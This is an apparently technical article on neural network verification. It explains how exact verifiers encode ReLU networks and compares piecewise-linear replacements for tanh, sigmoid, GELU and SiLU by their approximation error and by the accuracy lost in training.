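# Piecewise-linear replacements for smooth activations in exact neural network verification

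## Why do exact verifiers need piecewise-linear networks?

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, including the infinitely many inputs that no test set covers. The strongest tools are exact verifiers, which, given enough time, find either a proof or an input on which the network fails. Most exact verifiers accept only piecewise-linear networks, meaning networks whose input space divides into finitely many regions, on each of which the output is a linear function plus a constant. Many networks in use contain smooth functions such as tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU or softmax, so engineers who want an exact answer replace these with piecewise-linear functions. The replacement can reduce accuracy and increase solver time, and the verified network can differ from the one that runs.

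### Networks and queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies an activation function to z. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve from −1 to 1. SiLU (also called Swish) multiplies z by its sigmoid, and GELU multiplies z by the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

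A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the output, usually a linear inequality. The property holds if every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. Tools search for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output violates the condition. In the field's annual competition, the specification defines a counterexample, so "sat" means that one exists and "unsat" means that the property holds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

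The most studied query is local robustness, which asks whether a classifier keeps its answer when its input changes a little. Here is a tiny one, adapted from a toy network that Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use as their running example. A classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons that both depend on the sum s = x₁ + x₂:

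h₁ = max(s, 0)  and  h₂ = max(−s, 0)

The network's logits (the scores a classifier produces before softmax turns them into probabilities) are a constant 2.5 for class A and h₁ + h₂ for class B. At the input (0.25, 0.25), class B scores 0.5, so the network predicts A. To check whether it still predicts A when each input moves by up to 0.75, a verifier must determine whether A's lead over B, d = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, stays positive over the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.5 and 1.

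On this square, s ranges from −1 to 2. Since h₁ + h₂ is the absolute value of s, it is at most 2, so d is at least 0.5. The property therefore holds with a margin of 0.5, meaning that d exceeds the bound in the query by at least that much. A network with thousands of neurons has no such shortcut, so checking its properties requires a solver.

### Exact and merely sound

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Interval arithmetic, for instance, does it by propagating ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the example, it finds that h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, and concludes that d is at least 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the property, because it allows for h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 occurring together, which never happens. A verifier that has only this bound must answer "unknown".

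Given enough time, an exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, either proves the property or returns a true counterexample. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier reasons about the exact set of outputs the network can produce, whereas an incomplete one reasons about an outer approximation of that set. They add that a complete verifier also leaves some queries unanswered under a time limit, though a longer limit lets it answer more of them.

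Whether a method is exact can depend on the activation function alone. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, introduced VeriNet, a tool that uses the same basic algorithm for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. It is sound on all three but complete only on ReLU networks, because of how solvers represent ReLUs.

### How a ReLU becomes solver input

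Two families of solver do most of the exact work. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide logical formulas whose basic statements belong to some mathematical theory, in this case linear inequalities over the real numbers. For an SMT solver, the neuron h₁ is a choice between two cases:

either s ≥ 0 and h₁ = s, or s ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0

Once the solver has picked a case for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex method (the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities) can determine whether they have a solution. The example has two neurons, so there are four combinations of cases. Simplex finds no point with d ≤ 0 in any of them, so the solver returns "unsat" and the property holds.

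A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is too many to try unless the network is very small. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones choosing cases. Its algorithm treats s and h₁ as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violation with simplex steps, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing (after five attempts, in the paper's implementation). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) takes a related approach, in which a Boolean satisfiability solver proposes cases and a linear-programming solver checks them. When a partial choice is impossible, the satisfiability solver records the conflict and never tries any extension of that choice again.

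These refinements save time, but Reluplex is complete even without them. Katz and colleagues prove this by splitting every ReLU into its two linear cases. This leaves finitely many linear problems, and simplex can decide each one in finitely many steps.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers reach the same result by arithmetic. They minimise a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues introduce one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, for each neuron that needs it. Given a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation s, they replace h = max(s, 0) with four inequalities:

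h ≥ 0,  h ≥ s,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

People call this a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that traditionally switches off an inequality when it should not apply. For h₁ in the example, l = −1 and u = 2, so the inequalities are as follows.

| Inequality | With a = 0 | With a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ s | h ≥ s | h ≥ s |
| h ≤ 2a | h ≤ 0 | h ≤ 2 |
| h ≤ s + (1 − a) | h ≤ s + 1 | h ≤ s |
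| Together | h = 0, and s lies between −1 and 0 | h = s, and s lies between 0 and 2 |

The two columns are exactly the two pieces of the ReLU. A MILP solver that minimises d under these constraints returns 0.5, which proves the property and gives its margin.

The bounds matter even though any valid bounds give the same final answer. MILP solvers first let a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear one. With l = −1 and u = 2, this relaxation allows h to rise to 2(s + 1)/3, or 0.67 at s = 0, where the true value is 0. An older variant uses the single constant M = max(−l, u) = 2 on both sides and allows h to reach 1 at the same point. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the two variants and notes that the single constant gives slightly worse bounds. *SART* (2026) still uses the single constant in its encoding.

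Good bounds can also make the binary variable unnecessary. If s cannot be negative on the input region, the ReLU is h = s, and if s cannot be positive, it is h = 0. Only unstable neurons, whose pre-activations can fall on more than one linear piece, add to the search, and their number strongly affects solving time.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex, Ehlers's method and the MILP approach are all instances of an older scheme, branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on d. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If some input it tries gives d ≤ 0, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each one, usually more tightly. In the example, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting at s = 0 gives d ≥ 0.5 where s is positive and d ≥ 1.5 where s is negative, which completes the proof. A verifier can split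 either the input region or the individual ReLUs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that input splitting is inefficient when a network has many inputs, and that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient and still yields a complete verifier.

### Where the method stops

All of this relies on the ReLU becoming exactly linear after one split. If the neuron were tanh(s) instead, it would still be curved on the interval from 0 to 2 after a split at s = 0. A straight line between the curve's endpoints misses it by 0.28 at the midpoint. Splitting again at 1 reduces the midpoint errors to 0.08 and 0.04. More splits keep shrinking the error, but it never reaches zero, because tanh is not straight on any interval. Sigmoid, GELU and SiLU also can't be represented exactly by a finite list of linear cases, so the argument that made Reluplex complete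 does not apply to any of these functions.

A verifier can approximate the curve by enclosing it between straight lines and splitting the input region where the enclosure is too loose. If the property holds with any positive margin, fine enough splitting will eventually prove it, and if some input violates it outright, a fine enough search will eventually find one. The procedure can run forever only when the smallest value of d is exactly zero. But no one can tell beforehand whether a query is of that kind, and the procedure may take a long time even when it does finish.

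Current tools do verify smooth networks this way. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) notes that most earlier branch-and-bound methods targeted ReLU networks and did not carry over directly, and it provides a version for general smooth functions. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, includes that version. Other entrants, such as Bright, handle only ReLU activations. Only five of the 25 benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' overview table list a sigmoid, softmax or trigonometric function. Smooth networks can therefore be verified, but a definite answer is not guaranteed, and much of the machinery that the field has tuned for ReLU is not available for them.

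The alternative is to keep the smooth activation and use a solver that can handle harder arithmetic. The constraint y = sigmoid(z) is equivalent to (eᶻ + 1)·y = eᶻ, which is exact but involves an exponential and a product of unknowns. In an early example cited by Ehlers, a control problem, a network with 26 smooth nodes was already challenging for a state-of-the-art solver of this type.

Theoretical results suggest that smooth networks may be harder to verify exactly than ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding a query on a ReLU network is NP-complete, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) showed in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that this holds even when no layer has more than four neurons. For smooth networks in general, it is unknown whether any algorithm can always decide the query. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues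 (2023) proved that, for networks combining ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation called NLReLU, the question of whether such an algorithm exists is equivalent to a problem of Tarski's that has been open since the 1950s. However, Bournez and colleagues show that deciding the query is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU if the query tolerates a small error.

The equivalence is limited by its reliance on the NLReLU unit, which few people use. A positive answer to Tarski's problem would give an algorithm for ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks, but the proof of the converse needs this extra unit. The result with a tolerance is consistent with how branch-and-bound behaves, since a tolerance removes the borderline queries on which splitting may never end.

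### Three routes to an exact answer

Someone who wants an exact verifier's guarantee, and whose network would normally be smooth, can proceed in three ways.

Route A avoids the problem by training a piecewise-linear network from the start and deploying it. The verifier then checks the same function that runs, but how much accuracy the network loses by not using a smooth activation is an open question.

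Route B, conversion, starts from an existing smooth network. Engineers replace its activations with piecewise-linear ones, usually train it further to recover lost performance, and deploy the result. The converted network replaces the original, so the proof again applies to the deployed network. The open question is how well the converted network preserves the original's behaviour.

In Route C, the smooth network stays in use, but the verifier checks a piecewise-linear surrogate for it. The idea is older than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues describe earlier work that replaced sigmoids with piecewise-linear approximations, passed the result to SMT solvers, and refined the approximation whenever a counterexample proved spurious. That method could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

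Only route C needs an argument that a proof about the surrogate also holds for the smooth network. A counterexample is easy to check by running the input through the smooth network, but a proof is harder to transfer. Suppose the toy classifier, whose proof leaves a margin of 0.5, were the surrogate for a smooth network. If the smooth network's value of d could be 0.6 lower than the surrogate's somewhere on the square, class B might win at that point despite the surrogate's proof. Under route C, a proof about the network in use therefore needs both an "unsat" verdict and a bound on how far apart the two networks' outputs can be.

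## Which piecewise-linear functions replace tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU, and how close are they?

Closeness matters when the piecewise-linear function replaces an existing smooth one, as in conversion and in verifying a surrogate. A piecewise-linear network that is trained from scratch and deployed has no smooth original to match, so any activation that trains well will do.

The unit error is the largest difference between the smooth activation and its replacement over the pre-activations that can occur at a single neuron. Small unit errors can still produce a large difference at the network's output, because later layers can amplify and add up the errors of earlier ones.

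### The standard replacements

ReLU is the usual replacement for GELU and SiLU. All three functions approach z for large positive z and zero for large negative z, and they differ mainly around the origin. Leaky ReLU is max(γz, z), with γ between 0 and 1, so it has a small slope γ for negative inputs. People use it because a ReLU neuron can get stuck at zero during training. Leaky ReLU is no closer to GELU than ReLU is, because it is identical to ReLU for positive z and keeps falling for very negative z, where GELU returns to zero.

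For tanh, the standard replacement is hard-tanh, which has three pieces:

hard-tanh(z) = −1 if z < −1,  z if −1 ≤ z ≤ 1,  1 if z > 1

Hard-sigmoid has the same shape but rises from 0 to 1. With slope a, it is

hard-sigmoid(z) = max(0, min(1, a·z + 1/2))

and it becomes flat at z = ±1/(2a). *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) describes a general recipe for such functions, which is to take the tangent line at zero and clip it to the right range. For tanh the tangent is z itself, which gives hard-tanh. For the sigmoid it is z/4 + 1/2, which gives a slope of 1/4 and flat parts beyond ±2.

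Software libraries mostly use shallower slopes. *K-textures, a self-supervised hard clustering deep learning algorithm for satellite image segmentation* (2022) describes a TensorFlow version that has slope 1/5 and is flat beyond ±2.5. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.hardsigmoid* has slope 1/6 and is flat beyond ±3. Keras 3 uses the same function, according to Posit's documentation. In ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, the *HardSigmoid* operator has an adjustable slope that defaults to 0.2. The functions with slopes 1/5 and 1/6 differ by up to 0.083, so anyone who encodes a "hard-sigmoid" for a verifier should check which one the network uses.

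Exact verifiers can handle these functions directly. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, extended a method that tracks the exact set of values each layer can produce. The method splits this set into two parts at a ReLU, one for each linear piece, and into up to three at a hard-tanh or hard-sigmoid. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which is a reason to use as few pieces as possible.

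Hard-swish is piecewise quadratic, although its name suggests that it is piecewise linear. It is z multiplied by a hard-sigmoid, usually the one with slope 1/6, so between −3 and 3 it equals the parabola z²/6 + z/2. An exact verifier for piecewise-linear networks therefore cannot accept it without a further approximation. It is also not especially close to SiLU, the function it imitates, since the two differ by 0.142 at ±3.

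Softmax needs separate treatment, because it acts on a whole vector of scores, as does sparsemax, its piecewise-linear alternative.

### Unit errors

The table gives the largest error of each replacement when the pre-activation can be any real number.

| Smooth function | Replacement | Pieces | Unit error | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | hard-tanh | 3 | 0.238 | z = ±1 |
| sigmoid | hard-sigmoid, slope 1/4 | 3 | 0.119 | z = ±2 |
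| sigmoid | hard-sigmoid, slope 1/5 | 3 | 0.076 | z = ±2.5 |
| sigmoid | hard-sigmoid, slope 1/6 | 3 | 0.069 | z = ±1.32 |
| GELU | ReLU | 2 | 0.170 | z = ±0.75 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2 | 0.278 | z = ±1.28 |

The largest error of hard-tanh is 1 − tanh(1) = 0.238, at its corners z = ±1. For positive z, the error is z − tanh(z) up to 1, which grows, and 1 − tanh(z) beyond 1, which shrinks. The hard-sigmoid with slope 1/4 also has its largest error at its corners. That error is exactly half that of hard-tanh, because tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1 and the same formula turns this hard-sigmoid into hard-tanh.

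A shallower slope moves the corner outward, to where the sigmoid is closer to 1, but the line then runs below the curve before it reaches the corner. At slope 1/6, the corner error is only 0.047, but the largest error is 0.069, at z = 1.32, where the line is below the curve. A slope of about 0.177 makes the two errors equal, at 0.056. The corresponding tanh replacement has a slope of 0.71, corners at ±1.41 and a unit error of 0.112, less than half that of standard hard-tanh. Both versions have the same number of pieces, so standard hard-tanh is a poor choice if the aim is to stay close to an existing tanh network.

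ReLU differs from GELU by |z|·Φ(−|z|), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, and from SiLU by |z|·sigmoid(−|z|). Both errors are zero at the origin and approach zero far from it, but the SiLU error shrinks much more slowly. At z = ±3, ReLU differs from GELU by about 0.004 and from SiLU by about 0.142.

ReLU also lies on or above both curves everywhere, so the error always has the same sign. Lowering ReLU by 0.085 therefore halves the unit error for GELU, from 0.170 to 0.085, and lowering it by 0.139 halves the error for SiLU, from 0.278 to 0.139. The shift can be absorbed into the next layer's biases, so it adds no pieces. However, far from the origin, where plain ReLU is almost exact, the shifted function is off by about 0.085 for GELU and 0.139 for SiLU.

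All these figures are worst cases over the whole real line. If a verifier can show that a tanh neuron's pre-activation stays between −0.5 and 0.5, hard-tanh differs from tanh by at most 0.038 at that neuron.

### Sharpening a GELU

A GELU can be made to resemble a ReLU as closely as one likes. Write G for GELU and consider the sharpened version G(γz)/γ. This squeezes the curved part of GELU towards the origin by a factor γ and also makes it γ times smaller. Its distance from ReLU is |z|·Φ(−γ|z|). With u = γ|z|, this becomes

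(1/γ) · u·Φ(−u)

The second factor is the error of an ordinary GELU, which is at most 0.170, so the sharpened GELU's unit error is at most 0.170/γ. Making the GELU ten times sharper lowers this bound to 0.017.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, prove a looser version, with 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 in place of 0.170. They start from Φ(−u) written as the integral of the Gaussian density from u to infinity. The integration variable t is at least u over this range, so uΦ(−u) is at most the integral of t times the density. That integral equals the density at u, which never exceeds 1/√(2π).

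They needed this bound to show that a GELU version of their hand-designed ReLU transformer would make the same predictions. They multiplied the weights and constants entering each GELU by γ and divided the weights leaving it by γ, which didn't change the size of the network. Because they could choose γ freely, they made it large enough for the correct prediction to keep a margin of at least 1/2.

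Sharpening the activations of a trained GELU network, however, changes the function it computes. The result then holds for the sharpened network, and someone would still have to compare that network with the original. The scaling does show that ReLU is a good replacement at neurons whose pre-activations are usually large compared with 1.

### Using more pieces

When two or three pieces are too coarse, the usual remedy is interpolation. Divide the range of pre-activations into intervals, and on each one replace the curve f by the chord, the straight line joining its endpoints. On an interval from p to p + h, the difference between the curve and the chord at z has size

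½ · |f″(ξ)| · (z − p) · (p + h − z)

for some point ξ in the interval, where f″ is the second derivative of f. The product of the last two factors is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. This gives the standard bound:

error ≤ (h²/8) × the largest |f″| on the interval

Nineteen equal pieces are enough to approximate tanh on the range from −3 to 3 with an error of at most 0.01. The second derivative of tanh is largest at about z = ±0.66, where its size is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770. With n equal pieces, h = 6/n and the bound is 3.464/n², which is at most 0.01 when n is at least 18.6. The bound doesn't overestimate the number of pieces needed here, because 18 equal pieces give an error of 0.0101.

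The same calculation for the other functions, on the same range and with the same target, gives the following numbers.

| Function | Largest \|f″\| | Equal pieces for error 0.01 on [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.770 | 19 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 19 |
| SiLU | 0.500 | 15 |
| hard-swish | 0.333 | 13 |
| sigmoid | 0.096 | 7 |

The error bound is proportional to h², so doubling the number of pieces cuts it to a quarter. Reducing the bound from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 3.2 times as many pieces.

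### Placing the breakpoints

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method by Pulina and Tacchella that divided the range into intervals of equal width. Equal widths are simple but inefficient for tanh. Near z = 3, the curve is almost flat, with a second derivative of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a much wider piece would do. The curve is also almost straight near zero.

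With unequal widths, 11 pieces match the accuracy of 19 equal-width pieces. The table lists one way to place the 11 pieces. Each piece to the right of zero has a mirror image on the left.

| Piece | Width | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.43 to 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.0093 |
| 0.43 to 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.0097 |
| 0.75 to 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.0094 |
| 1.08 to 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.0092 |
| 1.48 to 2.05 | 0.57 | 0.0087 |
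| 2.05 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.0062 |

The pieces are narrowest where tanh bends most. Unequal pieces don't improve the approximation of hard-swish between −3 and 3, because the function is a parabola there and has a constant second derivative.

Finding good breakpoints by hand is tedious, and Schwartz and colleagues adapt a dynamic program that goes back to Bellman. It restricts the breakpoints to a fine grid. Let E(p, q) be the largest error of the chord from grid point p to grid point q, and let V(p, k) be the smallest worst-case error with which at most k pieces can cover everything from p to the right-hand end. In compact form, the recursion is

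V(p, k) = the minimum, over all q to the right of p, of max( E(p, q), V(q, k − 1) )

The program tries every possible end q for the first piece and covers the rest as well as possible with one fewer piece. The overall worst error is the larger of the first piece's worst error and the worst error on the rest.

For example, consider approximating tanh on [−3, 3] with three pieces, using a coarse grid that allows breakpoints only at whole numbers. If the first piece ends at −2, it contains no interior grid point, so its error counts as zero, but the smallest possible error for the other two pieces is 0.280. If the first piece ends at −1, its error is 0.086, and the best break for the rest is at 1, which also gives 0.086. Ending the first piece at 0 or later gives an error of at least 0.43. The program therefore places the breakpoints at −1 and 1. Hard-tanh has its corners at the same inputs,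 but the new function matches tanh there instead of taking the values −1 and 1, and its outer pieces slope gently.

The program measures errors only at grid points. Between them, the true error in this example reaches 0.092, which is still far below hard-tanh's 0.238, but a proof that relied on the measured 0.086 would be unsound. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction for this gap from bounds on the derivative. They left it out of their experiments, which used 1,000 grid points, because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand. That is reasonable for tanh on [−3, 3], where applying the interpolation bound to a single grid step shows that the true error can exceed the measured one by at most about 0.0000035. A guarantee should still include the correction, particularly for activations that bend more sharply.

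With memoization (storing each V(p, k) for reuse), the running time grows with the cube of the number of grid intervals and linearly with the number of pieces. One run also gives the lowest error for every smaller number of pieces. Schwartz and colleagues use these errors to divide a fixed total of pieces among a network's neurons. They tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each unit learns its own activation function and so needs its own breakpoints. In a tanh network, all neurons with the same range can share one run.

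Functions such as tanh and sigmoid are reportedly well approximated with up to five pieces. On [−3, 3], five well-placed pieces approximate tanh with an error of about 0.04. Whether that is close enough depends on the margin by which the property holds.

The measure of closeness also matters. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) fits a four-piece function to GELU by minimising the squared error over the whole real line. It uses this function only to compute gradients with less memory during training and keeps the true GELU for the network's output. The function has breakpoints at about −3.19, 0 and 3.19, and its largest error is 0.156, at the middle breakpoint. That is hardly better than a plain ReLU and much worse than a ReLU lowered by 0.085. The fit suits its purpose, but verification requires a bound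 on the worst-case error, which a small average error does not provide.

### Any such function is a sum of ReLUs

A tool that accepts only ReLU can still verify all these replacements. Schwartz and colleagues prove that any continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs. Let the breakpoints be z₁ < z₂ < … < zₖ₋₁, let the slopes of the k pieces be m₀, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁ from left to right, and let y₁ be the function's value at z₁. Then

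f(z) = y₁ − m₀·ReLU(z₁ − z) + m₁·ReLU(z − z₁) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(z − z₂) + … + (mₖ₋₁ − mₖ₋₂)·ReLU(z − zₖ₋₁)

The two sides are equal because they agree at z₁ and have the same slope on every linear piece. Left of z₁, only the first ReLU is active, and it contributes slope m₀. Between z₁ and z₂, only the second is active, with slope m₁. At z₂ the next ReLU switches on and adds m₂ − m₁, which makes the total slope m₂. At each later breakpoint, another ReLU changes the slope in the same way.

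Hard-tanh has breakpoints at −1 and 1, slopes 0, 1 and 0, and the value −1 at its first breakpoint. The formula gives

hard-tanh(z) = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1)

Hard-tanh equals −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1). At z = 0.5 this is −1 + 1.5 − 0 = 0.5, and at z = 2 it is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace each hard-tanh neuron. They have the same incoming weights, biases that differ by 2, and outgoing weights with opposite signs. The next layer's biases are adjusted to include the −1. Similarly, the hard-sigmoid with slope 1/6 is (ReLU(z + 3) − ReLU(z − 3))/6.

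The rewriting is exact, so it adds nothing to the unit error, but it enlarges the network. The 11-piece tanh becomes 11 ReLUs per neuron. Independent ReLUs would have 2¹¹ = 2,048 on/off combinations, but these all depend on the same z, so only 11 combinations can occur, one for each piece. A solver that receives them as unrelated neurons has to derive this restriction.

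## How much accuracy is lost by training with piecewise-linear activations?

In direct comparisons, using ReLU instead of GELU lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point for most image models and raises a language model's loss by about 1% or less. These figures are for networks trained from scratch, not for trained smooth networks that are then fine-tuned to use ReLU. There is less evidence on hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid, and most of it is about ten years old. Piecewise-linear networks can fail completely on tasks that use the network's derivatives.

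### Image models

The cleanest comparison comes from the design of ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modified a standard network one step at a time and trained each version with the same recipe on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing ReLU with GELU left accuracy unchanged at 80.6%, averaged over three random seeds.

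The next step removed most of the activations, leaving one per block, and accuracy rose to 81.3%. The number of activations therefore mattered more than their type. Using fewer activations also helps verification because fewer neurons can be unstable. However, Liu and colleagues removed activations only from the GELU version, so they showed that ReLU matches GELU only in the design with more activations.

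In *SimA*, Koohpayegani and Pirsiavash (2022) replaced GELU with ReLU in a version of DeiT-S, a vision transformer, whose attention they had rebuilt without softmax. Its ImageNet-1K accuracy was 79.8% with GELU and 79.6% with ReLU. They report only one figure for each version, so the difference may be due to chance.

The most recent comparison covers more architectures and is less favourable to ReLU. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or fully connected networks) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They also trained MaxViT-Tiny, which combines convolution and attention, on ImageNet-1K, and GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. "Noisy ReLU" in the table is ReLU with noise added only during training.

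| Network | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Noisy ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.6% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| MLP with RMSNorm | 44.7% | 48.4% | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| MLP with LayerNorm | 40.9% | 42.3% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 69.6% | 70.3% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| GPT-nano (test loss, lower is better) | 3.290 | 3.260 | not tested | 3.287 |

Shvetsov and colleagues call GELU the strongest general-purpose choice, and ReLU performs worse than GELU in every row of their table. They write that GELU has the best accuracy in four of the five classification settings, but in their table it is best in only three. SiLU is most accurate with RMSNorm, and squared ReLU, at 45.3%, is most accurate with LayerNorm.

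The ResNet-18 row is the most relevant to exact verification because the network's normalisation becomes a fixed linear operation after training, which makes the ReLU version piecewise-linear throughout. The ReLU version is 0.3 points less accurate than the GELU version and 0.5 points more accurate than the SiLU version.

The plain MLP is also piecewise-linear with ReLU, and there the loss is 4.5 points. Part of this may come from the set-up. The layers had no bias terms, and a ReLU network f without biases satisfies

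f(c·x) = c·f(x) for every c > 0

so doubling the input doubles all the logits and can never change the predicted class. A GELU network does not have this restriction. The gap shrinks to 1.4 points with LayerNorm, which adds a learned bias, but only to 3.7 with RMSNorm, which doesn't. That pattern fits the explanation, although LayerNorm also centres the activations, which could help ReLU for other reasons. The MLP set-up also used only five epochs of training, and this favours whichever activation learns fastest. An engineer who trains a ReLU MLP with biases for longer might lose much less than 4.5 points.

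### Language models

The largest direct test of plain ReLU is from 2023. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, trained a model of the OPT design with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. They varied the activation within one family:

z·sigmoid(βz)

In the family x·σ(βx), where σ is the sigmoid, SiLU has β = 1, GELU is close to β = 1.7, and ReLU is the limit as β grows. In "ReLU Strikes Back", Mirzadeh et al. trained language models with these three activations and with β = 8, following OPT's training recipe, and found very similar performance. GELU or SiLU is sometimes slightly better, but they argue that slightly longer training lets ReLU catch up.

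Their results are plotted as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to quantify. The original OPT models also use ReLU, so the training recipe may suit ReLU better than the other activations.

In the GPT-nano experiment, ReLU's test loss is 0.030 (0.9%) higher than GELU's. Both losses come from single runs, and three runs of squared ReLU in the same study differed by up to 0.018, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

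*Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) uses three seeds per activation to train BERT-small, a language model with 28.6 million parameters. The validation losses are 6.690 for ReLU, 6.688 for GELU and 6.696 for SiLU, and the differences are well within the variation between seeds. But each model was trained on only about three million tokens, and a loss of 6.69 means that it had barely started to learn, so these results are weak evidence about fully trained models.

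Comparisons of plain activations also miss a change in how people build language models. Llama and many others use SwiGLU, a gated unit that computes

SiLU(a)·b

where a and b are two different weighted sums of the same inputs. Changing SiLU to ReLU does not make this unit piecewise-linear, because ReLU(a)·b is a product of two linear functions wherever a is positive. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tests this kind of swap in a variant of the gated unit, with the rest of the architecture and training fixed. The ReLU version is slightly weaker than the GELU and SiLU versions and about as accurate as an ordinary SwiGLU model. An exact verifier for piecewise-linear networks could not accept any of them.

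Recent pretraining comparisons often test squared ReLU, which is also not piecewise-linear because it equals z² for positive z and zero otherwise. In *ParGLU* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 75 million parameters had a validation loss of 3.048 with squared ReLU and 3.064 with SwiGLU, using one seed. In *Training nGPT* (2026), SwiGLU instead had the lower training loss in larger models, of up to 30 billion parameters, and its advantage grew to 1%.

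Plain ReLU did worse than squared ReLU in GPT-nano, so it might trail SwiGLU by more than 1% in a large model. This inference combines results from different architectures, and a direct test could contradict it. If it holds, closing the gap would take more than "slightly longer" training, because *Training nGPT* estimates that a 1% difference in loss is worth a 20–25% speed-up of pretraining.

### Flat pieces and dead neurons

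ReLU can approximate any continuous function if the network is large enough, so its disadvantage may lie in training. Write a neuron as h = f(z), with z = w·x + b, and let L be the loss. The gradient for the neuron's weights is

(∂L/∂h) · f′(z) · x

where f′ is the slope of the activation. For ReLU the slope is exactly zero when z is negative. If z is negative on every training input, the neuron is dead. It outputs zero everywhere, and its weights receive no gradient that could revive it. A GELU neuron at z = −3 has a slope of about −0.012, which is small but still lets the weights move.

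Many neurons in ReLU networks output zero on most inputs without being dead. In GPT-nano, 89.0% of the pre-activations were negative with ReLU, and 89.3% with GELU. Shvetsov and colleagues trace the high share of negative pre-activations to the start of training. ReLU outputs are never negative, and under standard losses the average gradient at a positive pre-activation is non-negative when the weights are still random. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weights of later layers down, which makes more pre-activations negative.

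They also deliberately varied the share of zero outputs. Performance stayed almost flat until about 70% of the outputs were zero and then dropped sharply, although GPT-nano's performance held up until about 90%. Exact zeros can also help verification, because a neuron that is provably zero on the whole input region is stable.

Noisy ReLU helps separate training problems from limits on what ReLU can represent. The noise lets gradients reach neurons with negative pre-activations. After training, the unit reverts to ordinary ReLU, so the deployed network is piecewise-linear and any gain must come from better training. Noise recovers more than half of the gap between ReLU and GELU in the plain MLP, and all of it with RMSNorm. But it recovers only a tenth of the gap in GPT-nano, and it makes ResNet-18 and MaxViT-Tiny worse.

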